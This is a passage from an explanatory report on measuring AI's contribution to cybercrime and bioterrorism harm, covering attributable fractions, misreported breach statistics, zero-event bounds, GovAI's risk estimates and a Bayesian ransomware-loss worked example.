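Here p is the share of cases in which attackers used AI, and R is how many times as likely AI made each of those cases. Suppose attackers used AI in 400 of 1,000 cases (p = 0.4) and it made each of those 1.25 times as likely (R = 1.25). Without AI, 320 of the 400 would still have happened (400 ÷ 1.25), so the other 80, or 8% of all cases, are due to AI.

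| Share of cases involving AI | Each 1.25 times as likely | Twice as likely | Ten times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| 25% | 5% | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| 40% | 8% | 20% | 36% |
| 80% | 16% | 40% | 72% |

IBM's share of one in four could therefore mean that AI caused 5% of malicious breaches or more than 20%, depending on R.

The formula is based on the number of cases. For an estimate in dollars, p becomes the share of losses from cases involving AI, and R becomes the ratio of losses with AI to losses without it. If AI makes attacks 1.25 times as likely and also raises the loss per attack by 20%, R is 1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5. If cases involving AI make up half of all losses, one sixth of all losses are then due to AI.

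R is much harder to measure than p. Comparing attackers who use AI with those who don't is not enough, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Suppose there are 100 professionals, who succeed in 6% of attempts, and 100 amateurs, who succeed in 1%. Everyone makes the same number of attempts, and AI doesn't change anyone's success rate. If 80 of the professionals use AI but only 20 of the amateurs do, the AI users succeed in 5% of attempts and the others in 2%. An analyst who took R to be the ratio of these rates, 2.5, would wrongly conclude that AI caused 43% of the successful attacks.

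Attributable fractions for different causes can add up to more than 100%, because the same attack can be counted under more than one cause. If a criminal uses AI to exploit a flaw that the victim should have repaired months earlier, the attack might have failed without the AI and would have failed with the repair. An analyst could correctly find that 60% of attacks were due to AI and 70% to slow repairs, so evidence for one cause does not rule out the other.

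### How 31% and 80% became claims about AI

Verizon found that 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a vulnerability, with or without AI. Hackread misreported this in the headline of *Verizon DBIR*, writing that AI helped hackers exploit vulnerabilities in 31% of recent breaches. ThaiCERT then published a similar headline, citing Hackread.

The confusion may have started with Verizon's press release, which describes the 31% as vulnerability exploitation "in an AI world". Verizon's full report also contains a similar figure that is easy to mix up with it. When attackers sought help from Anthropic's models with getting into a network, 32% of the techniques involved exploiting vulnerabilities. The 31% is the share of all breaches that began with a vulnerability, and neither figure shows how many breaches involved AI. If 310 of 1,000 breaches began with a vulnerability, attackers could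 have used AI in ten of those or in 300.

The other figure comes from *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by two researchers at MIT Sloan and two employees of the company Safe Security. They examined 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024 and attributed 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to groups that use AI. Their table lists eight such groups, from LockBit with 815 attacks to Funksec with 74. The eight totals add up to 2,272, so they counted every attack by a listed group, whether or not there was any sign of AI in it.

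If these groups had used AI in a tenth of their attacks, p would be about 8% instead of 81%. With an R of 1.25, AI would then account for 1.6% of the attacks.

The evidence that the groups used AI at all also looks thin. For Akira, which carried out 314 attacks, the researchers cite an article titled as a warning that the group was poised to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025. They also describe WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered, though these 2017 attacks spread automatically through ordinary programming.

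The claim became stronger each time somebody repeated it. The body of the paper attributes the attacks to groups that use AI, but its summary says that AI "drives" 80% of ransomware attacks. *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025), which covered the study, describes the attacks as "powered" by AI.

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the ransomware groups, called the findings "almost complete nonsense", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. MIT Sloan took the paper off its website, said it was updating the paper after recent reviews, and removed references to it from Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*. Siegel replied that the main points were that ransomware groups increasingly use AI and that somebody should find a way to measure this. Those points are reasonable, but the 80% figure did not measure the groups' use of AI.

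Similar figures still appear. In October 2026, CBS News ran the headline *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. Before using such a number, an estimator needs to know whether "linked" means that the group behind the attack uses AI, that AI was used in that particular attack, or that AI caused the harm.

### Comparing periods and crimes

A before-and-after comparison projects forward the level of harm from before criminals adopted AI and subtracts that projection from the harm that occurred. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims for one crime in the year before a new AI tool appears and 1,300 in the year after. If nothing else changed, 300 of the 1,300 claims, or 23%, are due to the tool. But claims might have risen anyway, perhaps because the insurer had more customers.

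An analyst can estimate how much a crime would have grown without AI by looking at a second crime that AI helps less. Suppose claims for the first crime rose from 1,000 to 1,300 after an AI tool became available, while claims for the second rose by 10%. The analyst would then expect the first crime to have reached 1,100 claims without the tool, which leaves 200 extra claims, or 15% of the 1,300. Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison. It assumes that both crimes would have grown at the same rate without AI, and that growth in one does not affect the other.

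Woods reports that the frequency of Coalition's email-compromise claims rose by 30% in late 2025 and kept rising in 2026, while its overall claim frequency was fairly stable from 2022 to 2025. Email compromise used to take a lot of manual work, such as writing messages, breaking into inboxes and searching them for valuable information. AI can increasingly do all of this, and Woods sees growing evidence that it contributed to the rise.

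If email claims rose and the total did not, other claims must have fallen. Suppose email claims rose from 300 to 390 while other claims fell from 700 to 610, a drop of 13%. If email claims would have fallen by the same proportion without AI, there would have been about 261, so AI would account for a third of the 390. A simple before-and-after comparison of email claims would put AI's share at 23%.

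There are several reasons not to use either figure yet. AI also helps with ransomware and transfer fraud, the comparison crimes, which would make the estimate too low. But criminals may have moved from those crimes to email compromise because AI made it more profitable. The fall in other claims would then be partly an effect of AI, and treating it as the normal trend would make the estimate too high. Woods also compares different periods, setting a rise in late 2025 against a total that was stable over four years.

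Some of the change in a category may also come from how claims are classified. A criminal who takes over an inbox but fails to get any money may produce an email-compromise claim instead of a transfer-fraud claim. Coalition's transfer-fraud rate fell by 18% in 2025, from about 0.51% of policies to 0.42%. If email compromise rose 30% to reach its 2025 rate of 0.47%, it gained about 0.11 percentage points, slightly more than the 0.09 that transfer fraud lost. Better checks on payments could therefore have moved many cases from transfer fraud to email compromise. Coalition could test this by counting every claim that began with a compromised inbox, whatever happened next.

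Timing can also rule out some explanations. Woods mentions EvilTokens, an AI-enabled service that rents phishing tools to criminals. It emerged in February 2026, so it may have contributed to the continued rise but could not have caused the increase in late 2025.

### Why more AI-assisted phishing did not mean more breaches

Verizon compared what attackers asked Anthropic's models to help with to how breaches began. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, more than any other method. Yet 16% of breaches began with phishing, a share that has barely changed for several years.

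Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations. AI can help inexperienced criminals write better English, but that may not fool more employees. This would be a case where p is high and R is close to 1.

The comparison can't establish this by itself. If breaches rose from 1,000 to 1,300 and phishing's share stayed at 16%, the number that began with phishing would have risen from 160 to 208. Verizon can't use its own totals to check whether breaches rose, because it also collected more records. Its dataset leaves out fraud against individuals, where better writing might matter more. The data on AI use also continue for four months after the breach data end.

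Still, the result makes it harder to treat AI use as a measure of AI's effect. Attackers sought less help with exploiting vulnerabilities than with phishing, but it was the share of breaches starting with vulnerabilities that rose, from 20% to 31%. One possible reason is that AI helps more with exploits than with phishing emails. Another is that attackers had more unfixed systems to choose from. Verizon's data imply that, across a similar number of organisations, about 80 million instances of known exploited vulnerabilities were still unfixed four weeks after detection in 2024, compared with 184 million in 2025.

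### Criminal forums and AI-written spam

Researchers can also study criminals' adoption of AI directly. For *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs* (2023), Sophos examined four criminal forums. On two of them, it found only about 100 posts about AI, compared with about 1,000 about cryptocurrency in the same period, and many members doubted that the tools were useful. When Sophos repeated the study in early 2025, it found only slightly more enthusiasm.

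Those findings are old, and AI has improved enormously since. Forum posts also measure discussion, not use. Groups have good reason to keep profitable methods secret, and sellers of "criminal chatbots" have good reason to advertise them even if they are useless. The forums' job markets may be more informative. If AI were replacing hired help, there should be fewer advertisements for translators and malware programmers, or lower prices for their work.

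Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with the email security company Barracuda to estimate how much malicious email is written by AI. Barracuda published the results in *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025). The researchers trained software to recognise AI-written text, treating emails from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as human writing. By April 2025, the software classified 51% of spam as AI-generated, but only 14% of emails used in business email compromise.

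The lower figure helps check how much of Coalition's rise AI-written messages could explain. If the number of emails stayed the same and 14% were AI-written, those emails would have to succeed about three times as often as the others to increase successful attacks by 30%. Better wording alone probably doesn't have so large an effect. Criminals may have used AI much more by late 2025, sent more emails with its help, or used it to search inboxes. Part of the rise may also be unrelated to AI.

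As more criminals adopt AI, p will approach 100% and the attributable fraction will depend almost entirely on R. An R of 1.25 would then mean that AI caused about 20% of cases, and an R of 2 would mean about 50%.

### The surge of autumn 2026

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with access to other models that had been resold illegally. The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. This suggests AI mostly increased the number of attempts.

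Several other records point to a real increase, though the size of the increase differs greatly between them. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026). Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. But a single break-in at a shared supplier can lead hundreds of its customers to file separate reports.

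The insurance broker Marsh recorded a smaller rise. Its clients reported 105 incidents in the last two weeks of October, against 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). If the incidents were independent, these counts are consistent with a true increase of about 1.6-fold to 3.1-fold, so chance alone does not explain the rise. It could still reflect an unusually quiet May, a regular autumn peak or growth in Marsh's client list.

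Meredith Schnur, who leads Marsh's cyber practice in the US and Canada, attributes a significant number of the incidents to AI. She also blames organisations for taking longer to contain attacks. If AI caused the entire increase, it would account for 57 of the 105 incidents, or 54%. If it caused half, it would account for 27%. Both figures measure only the effect of changes since May, so they exclude the uplift from AI that many criminals were already using by then.

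Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance companies about breaches in October, and most reported a dramatic increase. Many put it between 30% and 100% (BNN Bloomberg, *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*, 2026). Some compared October with the same period of 2025 and others with the rest of 2026, so the range does not describe a single trend. This detail is easily lost. For example, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) opens with the claim that breaches have doubled since last year, which is the top of the range.

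The Israeli company Sygnia, which helps victims of attacks, had to turn away as many of them on October 29 as between January and June. Rejections are a poor measure of how much attacks have increased, because they can rise sharply once a company is full. If a firm can take 100 cases a month and requests rise from 101 to 120, rejections rise from one to 20, although demand has grown by less than a fifth.

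Requests for help can exaggerate the increase too. The cloud security company Wiz reported that requests to investigate suspected breaches had tripled. Some suspicions turn out to be wrong, and people probably become more suspicious after weeks of alarming news. Victims who are turned away by one firm will also call others. If 100 victims each call one firm, there are 100 requests, but if half of the victims have to call three firms, there are 200.

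Harm may also have grown more slowly than the number of break-ins. The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reports that the wave of attacks overloaded even the ransomware gangs. A gang that breaks into three times as many companies but can't negotiate with many more of them will not collect three times as much in ransom.

### Rival explanations and how to test them

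Researchers using AI found long-hidden flaws in the programming language PHP, and on October 21 European governments took websites offline in response. Attackers may have exploited such flaws with or without using AI themselves. If a criminal used an ordinary script to exploit a flaw that researchers had found with AI, the harm might not have happened without AI, but the criminal would not have misused AI. That harm belongs in an estimate of AI's total effect on cybercrime, but not in an estimate of AI misuse.

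It is uncertain how often this happens. In July, a VulnCheck researcher said in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) that AI was so far helping vulnerability research more than exploitation. The PHP flaws came to light three months later, and one flaw in such widely used software can matter more than hundreds of others.

The explanations in the table could all be partly true.

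| Explanation for the surge | What else it would lead to | Data that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI to attack more targets | More attempts per group, and less time between the steps of an attack | Victims' logs, seized servers and AI companies' records |
| Researchers find more flaws with AI, and criminals exploit them | Many victims using recently patched software | The flaw used in each break-in, who found it and how |
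| Organisations repair and contain attacks more slowly | A higher success rate, even for old methods | Attempts and successes against the same flaws over time |
| A few break-ins affect many organisations | Groups of reports about the same supplier | Counts of separate break-ins as well as victims |
| Victims report more, or contact several firms | More false alarms, minor incidents and duplicates | Matched lists of victims, and claims above a fixed loss |
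| May was quiet, or autumn is usually busy | Similar differences in earlier years | Weekly counts over several years, per client |

AI probably contributed to the surge. The UK centre has described how attackers used it, and Marsh's increase is too large to be chance. But none of these organisations has published a measured value of R, and government statements do not provide one either. According to Kobie, the British prime minister has said that attackers used AI against the Department for Work and Pensions, but this shows only that AI was involved.

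Response firms could measure p by taking a random sample of their cases and recording for each whether they confirmed that the attacker used AI, suspected it, looked for it and found nothing, or did not look. The last two answers need to be separate because not looking for AI use is not evidence that the attacker worked without it.

To estimate R, researchers could follow the same criminal groups over time, using seized servers or leaked records. Suppose groups that adopted AI went from 10 break-ins a month to 15, while similar groups that didn't went from 10 to 12. R would then be 15/12, or 1.25. Researchers would also need to check that the adopters weren't already growing faster, because a group that is hiring people and buying better tools may take up AI at the same time.

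## When past incidents are few or out of date

Counting cases and working out AI's share of them both depend on a record of past incidents. There are almost no recorded biological attacks aided by AI. Cyberattacks have a long record, but much of it predates the AI models that attackers can use today. Short or old records can still inform an estimate, though often less than they seem to.

### What zero events prove

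Suppose a country has gone 30 years without a certain kind of attack. The attack may be impossible, or it may happen about once a century and not have happened yet. If attacks are independent and the yearly rate is constant, the chance of seeing none is:

**chance of no events = e ^ (−yearly rate × number of years)**

The chance of seeing no attacks falls to 5% when the yearly rate times the number of years is about 3. After n years without an attack, the 95% upper limit on the yearly rate is therefore about 3/n. For 30 years without an attack, the limit is 0.1 attacks per year, or one every ten years. At any higher rate, there would have been a more than 95% chance of at least one attack in those 30 years.

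One common rule for a best guess, as opposed to an upper limit, adds half an event to the count, so zero events in 30 years gives 0.5/30, or about 1.7% a year. If an attack would cost $50 billion, the expected loss is about $830 million a year at that rate and $5 billion a year at the upper limit of 10%. Which figure to use depends on what the estimator believed before looking at the record.

The rule also requires comparable years. If AI has been able to give serious help with biology for only two years, only those two count for an AI-aided attack, and the limit is 1.5 attacks a year, which is too high to be useful. Adding countries helps less than it seems to. Ten countries with 30 years each without an attack have 300 country-years, so the limit for each country falls to 1% a year, but the limit for the ten together is still 10%.

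Finally, the rule assumes that any event would have been recorded. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a GovAI report, gives the example of the poison ricin. The United States has had about eight public ricin incidents this century, or 0.3 a year, but some specialists Righetti interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year intended to use it. If only one attempt in 30 becomes public, 30 years without a public attempt would be consistent with up to three attempts a year.

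### Choosing a comparison class

When an event has no past cases, an estimator can use a comparison class, a set of recorded events that seem similar enough to suggest a rate. Righetti, for example, needed to know how often a person with a science degree would try to make a virus to start an epidemic.

| Comparison class | Attempts per million people per year | Righetti's reading |
|---|---|---|
| People with beliefs that might motivate such an attack, times the share who act violently on extreme beliefs | 0.00002 to 0.01 | Too low |
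| Past attempts to obtain biological weapons | About 0.01 | Usable |
| Plots to assassinate US presidents | About 0.1 | Usable |
| Survey of specialists and superforecasters | 0.01 to 100 | Too high |

Righetti estimates that about 20 million people worldwide have a science degree and enough money to try. That group would make one attempt every 2,500 years at the lowest rate in the table and 2,000 attempts a year at the highest. Righetti settled on 0.03 attempts per million people a year, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3.

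Even the figure based on past attempts depends on judgement. One database lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, none of whom used a virus to start an epidemic. A reviewer had to decide which of those with science degrees might have done so if they had been able to, and counted about two.

A rate depends as much on its denominator as on the number of events. Righetti divides 32 assassination plots since the Second World War by 400 million person-years, which gives 0.08 plots per million person-years. The whole US population lives through 400 million person-years in a little over a year, so the denominator must cover a much smaller group. Using all Americans since the war instead would give about 0.002 per million, almost 50 times less.

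### GovAI's bioterrorism estimate

In Righetti's scenario, one to five people, not directed by any organisation or state, release a virus that kills more than 10,000 people. The estimate is the product of six factors.

| Factor | Main basis |
|---|---|
| People with a given level of education and enough money | US education and wealth statistics, scaled up to the world |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | Expert judgement, because Righetti found no public trial |
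| Share of those who would also succeed outside one | Records of terrorist plots, assassination attempts and large heists |
| Attempts per person per year | The comparison classes above |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | Mostly private conversations with experts |
| Deaths in such an epidemic | Natural epidemics |

The result is a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic each year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. Righetti then imagines an AI that lets another 10 in every 100 science graduates make a virus and also helps them plan an attack. With no new safeguards, the yearly chance rises to 1.0%, with a range from 0.15% to 13%. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimate was 0.1% without this AI and 0.6% with it. They had already read a draft with Righetti's reasoning, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Some reviewers' ranges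 for the same factor did not overlap.

About half of the increase comes from an assumption that no experiment has tested. Righetti doubles the rate at which science graduates and less educated people attempt an attack, because people who expect to succeed may be more willing to try. Multiplying the central values gives a yearly chance of about 1.1% with that assumption and 0.7% without it, compared with 0.2% for the baseline. (The published figures differ slightly because they come from a simulation.)

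Righetti puts the expected deaths at 2,000 a year without the AI and 14,000 with it, and values the difference at about $100 billion a year. But 2,000 appears to be the median of the simulated results, which range from 146 to 35,000. The expected number of deaths is the mean, which would be about 9,000 if the results are lognormally distributed.

The historical record is too short to show whether the yearly chance is 0.15% or 1%. Thirty years without an incident would have a 96% probability at the lower rate and a 74% probability at the higher one, so such a record is only weak evidence for the lower rate. It would take about 2,000 years without an incident to put the upper limit at 0.15%. Researchers can test some of the separate factors much sooner, especially the share of people who could do the laboratory work.

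### GovAI's estimate for computer worms

A worm is malware that spreads from one computer to another by itself. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti study worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. Only two such worms have caused at least $1 billion in damage since 2009, both in 2017. WannaCry caused about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion. That implies a chance of around 13% each year of a worm this damaging, and expected damage on the order of $1 billion a year.

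With only two events, chance alone makes the rate very uncertain. The 95% range runs from one worm in about 65 years to nearly one every two years. The two worms were also not independent, because both used hacking tools that a group had taken from the US National Security Agency and published in April 2017. Counting them as one event would halve the rate to about 6% a year.

The choice of period makes a larger difference. A list by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer includes 17 major worms of all kinds. Thirteen appeared from 1999 to 2004, about two a year, and four from 2005 to 2023, about one every five years. The average over the whole period, about two every three years, is too low for the early years and too high for the later ones. Halstead and Righetti distrust the list's damage figures but think the decline is real, because email filters improved and software companies began installing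 security updates by default. One such change raised the share of Windows XP users with current updates from 5% to 90%.

The old cases are still useful for estimating how willing people are to carry out attacks. Before 2005, many hackers with little skill released worms, some apparently just to show what they could do. This suggests that others would do the same if AI gave them the ability. An estimate can therefore use the early record for willingness and the later one for current ability.

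Halstead and Righetti divide attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, they multiply the chance that it could release such a worm, the chance that it would, and the damage. Both probabilities come from their judgement and a survey with 21 respondents in its first round and 17 in its second. They estimated the damage themselves, at $1 billion to $150 billion.

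They then suppose that a freely downloadable AI without safeguards lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write extremely powerful exploits within three months. This assumption adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. When asked directly, the median expert gave a 41% chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 under this assumption, 3.5 times the figure without it. The median superforecaster's estimate tripled to 15%.

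The respondents agreed more on the size of the increase than on the starting level. The median expert estimated that all such worms would cause $15 billion in damage in 2026 without the AI advance, and the median superforecaster estimated $10 billion. Halstead and Righetti consider these totals implausible because they are about ten times the estimate based on past incidents. Applying the respondents' multiplier of two to five to a baseline from past incidents would be safer than using their totals, though the multiplier is still a judgement.

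The survey also shows how quickly forecasts can go out of date. In 2025 the median respondents expected AI to reach this level around 2030 or later. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was far better at writing exploits than earlier models. Halstead and Righetti now call those dates conservative.

### When old rates stop applying

Verizon's latest breach data end in October 2025, before Mythos Preview and OpenAI's Astra came out. By December 2026, the midpoint of the period the data cover is 19 months old. If break-ins had held steady at 100 a month until October 2025 and then grown by 5% a month, there would have been about 189 in November 2026. An estimate based on the old rate would miss nearly half of them.

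Lower costs can also create kinds of victims that don't appear in past incidents. Criminals have no reason to spend $1,000 attacking a company that would yield $500, but they do if AI cuts the cost to $100. Better defences can have the opposite effect, as they did for worms after 2004. Some factors probably change slowly, such as the cost of rebuilding a company's computers, so an old figure for that cost may still be usable when an old figure for the number of attempted attacks is not.

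One remedy is to give older data less weight. An analyst chooses a half-life, the time after which an observation counts half as much:

**weight = 0.5 ^ (age ÷ half-life)**

Suppose a crime had 100 cases a year for three years and then 200 in the fourth. The simple average is 125. With a half-life of one year, the weights are 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the weighted average is 153. This is closer to the latest figure but still below it, because an average of past values always lags behind a rising trend. A shorter half-life reduces the lag but leaves fewer effective observations, so chance has more influence.

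Giving recent years more weight can move an estimate for rare events in the wrong direction. Two major worms in the 16 years to 2025 give a rate of 12.5% a year. With a half-life of three years, the weighted rate falls to about 7%, because both worms appeared in 2017 and the following years were quiet. But AI's ability to write exploits was improving fast at the end of that period, and quiet years are weak evidence of safety if the conditions that produced them are disappearing.

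Another remedy is to test for a break in the trend. The analyst fits a trend to the data before a certain date, projects it forward with a range, and checks whether later observations fall outside that range. Suppose there were 50 break-ins a month for a year, then 225 in the next three months instead of the expected 150. If break-ins are independent, chance would usually keep the three-month total within about 27 of 150, so 225 is strong evidence of a change. But if they come in campaigns that each hit ten victims, chance would usually keep the total only within about 85 of 150, so 225 is weak evidence.

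An analyst testing whether incidents rose after a certain date should choose that date before looking at the data. It could be the day a powerful model becomes available to criminals, for example. Someone who tries 20 dates with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time should expect one false alarm. Late reports can also hide a real rise.

### What capability tests can replace

Tests of AI models produce results within days, long before breach reports do. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model writes exploits. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% range: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months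 ahead.

Whether this counts as a break from the trend depends on what the trend includes. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos did not break the trend, given its size and the time that had passed. In his view, the real break was that developers could again make models larger. An estimate of this year's harm depends more on the level models have reached than on what caused the jump, but a projection for the next two years also depends on whether the jump will be repeated.

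The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in model usage to help selected organisations search their software, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in the heavily checked code of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, and four of its other reports were false alarms.

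The UK's AI Security Institute also tested the model, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. However, as Quinn wrote for the news site Digit, the tests could not show whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

A seven-month lead on an index does not translate directly into more harm. If harm doubled every year and followed the index exactly, seven months would mean about 50% more harm. But Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so criminals could not simply start using it in April. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) objects more generally that practical constraints may stop attackers from using a capability often, and that the possible damage varies greatly between capabilities. SaferAI used benchmarks to help experts judge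 the chance of success, which is more defensible than treating a score as a measure of harm.

### Near misses, blocked attempts and trials

Near misses are more common than disasters and can show how bad a disaster could be. WannaCry stopped spreading after seven hours because its code contained an accidental "kill switch". NotPetya's makers designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions of either could have caused about $100 billion in damage, roughly ten times the actual cost of NotPetya and 100 times that of WannaCry.

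Near misses are less useful for estimating frequency. Suppose there were ten in 30 years and none became a disaster. The 95% upper limit on the chance that a near miss becomes a disaster is about 26%. With one near miss every three years, the disaster rate could be as high as nearly 9% a year, which is only slightly below the 10% limit derived from 30 years without a disaster. To narrow the estimate, an analyst needs separate evidence about what prevented the disasters and how reliably it would do so again.

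Blocked requests could provide evidence of how many people want to cause harm, which is one of the hardest factors to estimate. But a blocked request counts as a prevented attack only if the person meant harm and might have succeeded without the block. If a provider blocks 1,000 requests about dangerous biology, 1% come from people who mean harm, and 1% of those people could have carried out an attack, the blocks prevented an expected 0.1 attacks. Neither percentage is known, and even the five biological cases that Anthropic published may not have involved people who meant harm.

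Uplift studies measure AI's effect most directly, provided that researchers randomly choose who gets the AI and use a safe substitute for the dangerous task. Suppose one of 100 people succeeds without AI and 11 of 100 succeed with it. The increase is 10 percentage points, the threshold in Righetti's scenario, with a 95% range from about 4 to 16 points. Because only one person succeeded without AI, the ratio is far less certain, and AI could have made success anywhere from 1.4 to more than 80 times as likely.

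A trial in which everyone fails, like a record with no attacks, doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If none of 30 participants succeeds, the success rate could still be as high as about 10%. Applied to Righetti's figure of 20 million science graduates, that rate would mean 2 million people could succeed.

Volunteers may also behave differently from attackers. Righetti estimates that only a third of would-be attackers who put in a month of work would continue for three months, and only 8% for a year. A trial that pays people to finish could therefore overstate how often attackers would succeed. But a short trial could miss the few attackers who persist, and Righetti's survey implied that most successes by science graduates without AI would come from people who work for at least a year.

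### Whether to wait for incidents

The argument against waiting for incident data is that they arrive after the harm. That delay is tolerable for invoice fraud, where early losses are small and companies can adapt. It is much less tolerable when the first event could kill millions, or when a developer has released a model that anyone can download and nobody can recall. The National Academies concluded that AI is changing cybersecurity faster than the mechanisms society has relied on for security can keep up. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy think tank IAPS, used capability tests to argue for urgent government action, without waiting for a rise in attacks.

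The history of computer worms gives some support to both sides. Companies improved their defences after a series of damaging attacks. Learning from incidents worked because the attacks were survivable and the attackers' tools did not improve much faster than the defences.

Critics of acting on scenarios reply that a scenario without supporting evidence can justify anything, because multiplying a tiny invented probability by an enormous invented loss gives a large number that nobody can check. Something close to this happened in the worm survey, where the median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance to damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion in 2026. That answer alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected yearly damage, which is at least as much as the whole historical record suggests. It also concerns losses far above the $150 billion that Halstead and Righetti treat as a rough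 upper limit. An answer of 0.01% would have added a tenth as much, and no available evidence could show which answer was better.

This is a good reason to reject scenarios whose factors no evidence supports, but not to estimate every unprecedented harm at zero. The respondents asked about worms probably overestimated the baseline damage, but they also expected AI to advance much more slowly than it did. An estimator can limit both errors by using several comparison classes, publishing the result for each, and stating in advance which trial results or trends would change the estimate.

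The evidence a decision needs also depends on its cost and whether it can be reversed. Righetti estimates the additional harm from AI in the bioterrorism scenario at roughly $10 billion to $1 trillion a year. Even at the low end, a safeguard that prevented a tenth of that harm would be worth $1 billion a year, so one costing $100 million would be easy to justify. The same estimate would be much too uncertain to justify a ban on AI in biology, which could delay new medicines and cost far more. Righetti likewise recommends targeted safeguards, comparing them to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars.

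## Building an estimate from the data and testing it

Ransomware makes a good worked example because public records contain both its frequency and its severity. This example estimates the average ransomware loss per small firm in 2027, where a small firm is one with yearly revenue below $25 million. The calculation starts from insurance claims, adds an expert's opinion and an assumed effect of AI, and produces a range that can be tested against later claims.

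### Starting from the claims

Coalition's customers filed claims at a rate of 1.54% in 2025, according to Help Net Security, and 21% of the claims were for ransomware. That gives a ransomware claim rate of 0.32% a year, which matches the rate Coalition reports directly. At $269,000 per claim, the expected loss from ransomware is about $870 per policy a year.

Coalition's press release gives the average loss as $269,000, but Help Net Security and Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) both give $262,000. Weighting the averages for the three kinds of ransomware claim by their shares gives about $261,000, which fits the lower figure. The two figures differ by less than 3%, which is too little to matter here.

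Figures from US state regulators provide a rougher check. *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026) reports that domestic insurers had 56,323 cyber claims and 5.84 million policies in 2025. The number of policies grew by 33% during the year, so many were in force for only part of it. Dividing the claims by the average of the policy counts at the start and end of the year gives a claim rate of about 1.1%. If 21% of those claims were also for ransomware, the ransomware rate would be 0.23%, somewhat below Coalition's.

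### Combining the claims with an expert's estimate

Suppose an expert thinks the true rate for small firms is 0.6%. An estimator could average the two rates, but a simple average ignores how much evidence stands behind each. The gamma-Poisson method solves this by expressing the expert's opinion as if it were data. It assumes that attacks follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events at a steady rate, and that the expert's uncertainty about the rate follows a gamma distribution, a curve that can't go below zero. With these two assumptions, combining the sources only takes addition:

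**combined rate = (expert's attacks + recorded attacks) ÷ (expert's firm-years + recorded firm-years)**

A firm-year is one firm observed for one year. In this example, the expert's opinion counts as much as data from 5,000 firm-years, which would contain 30 attacks at an attack rate of 0.6% a year. Coalition has more than 100,000 policyholders, so its claims cover roughly 100,000 firm-years. The example gives the claims data one tenth of its full weight because firms that buy insurance may differ from those that don't.

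| Source | Firm-years | Attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 5,000 | 30 | 0.60% |
| Coalition's claims at full weight | 100,000 | 323 | 0.32% |
| Coalition's claims at one-tenth weight | 10,000 | 32.3 | 0.32% |
| Expert plus claims at one-tenth weight | 15,000 | 62.3 | 0.42% |

At $269,000 per attack, the combined rate gives an expected loss of about $1,120 per firm. The claims supply 10,000 of the 15,000 firm-years, so they have two thirds of the weight in the combined rate. Insurers have long used a similar weighting, called credibility, and the textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) shows that it gives the same result in this case.

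The method is most useful when records are short. Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2006), in *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference*, imagine a bank facing an event that happens once a century on average. The bank has two years of records, and the event occurred once in that time. From the records alone, the estimated rate is one event every two years. If an expert correctly estimates the rate at once a century, and that estimate is given the weight of 50 years of records, the combined estimate is about 3% a year (1.5 events in 52 years), which is still above the true rate of 1% but much closer to it.

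### Choosing the weights

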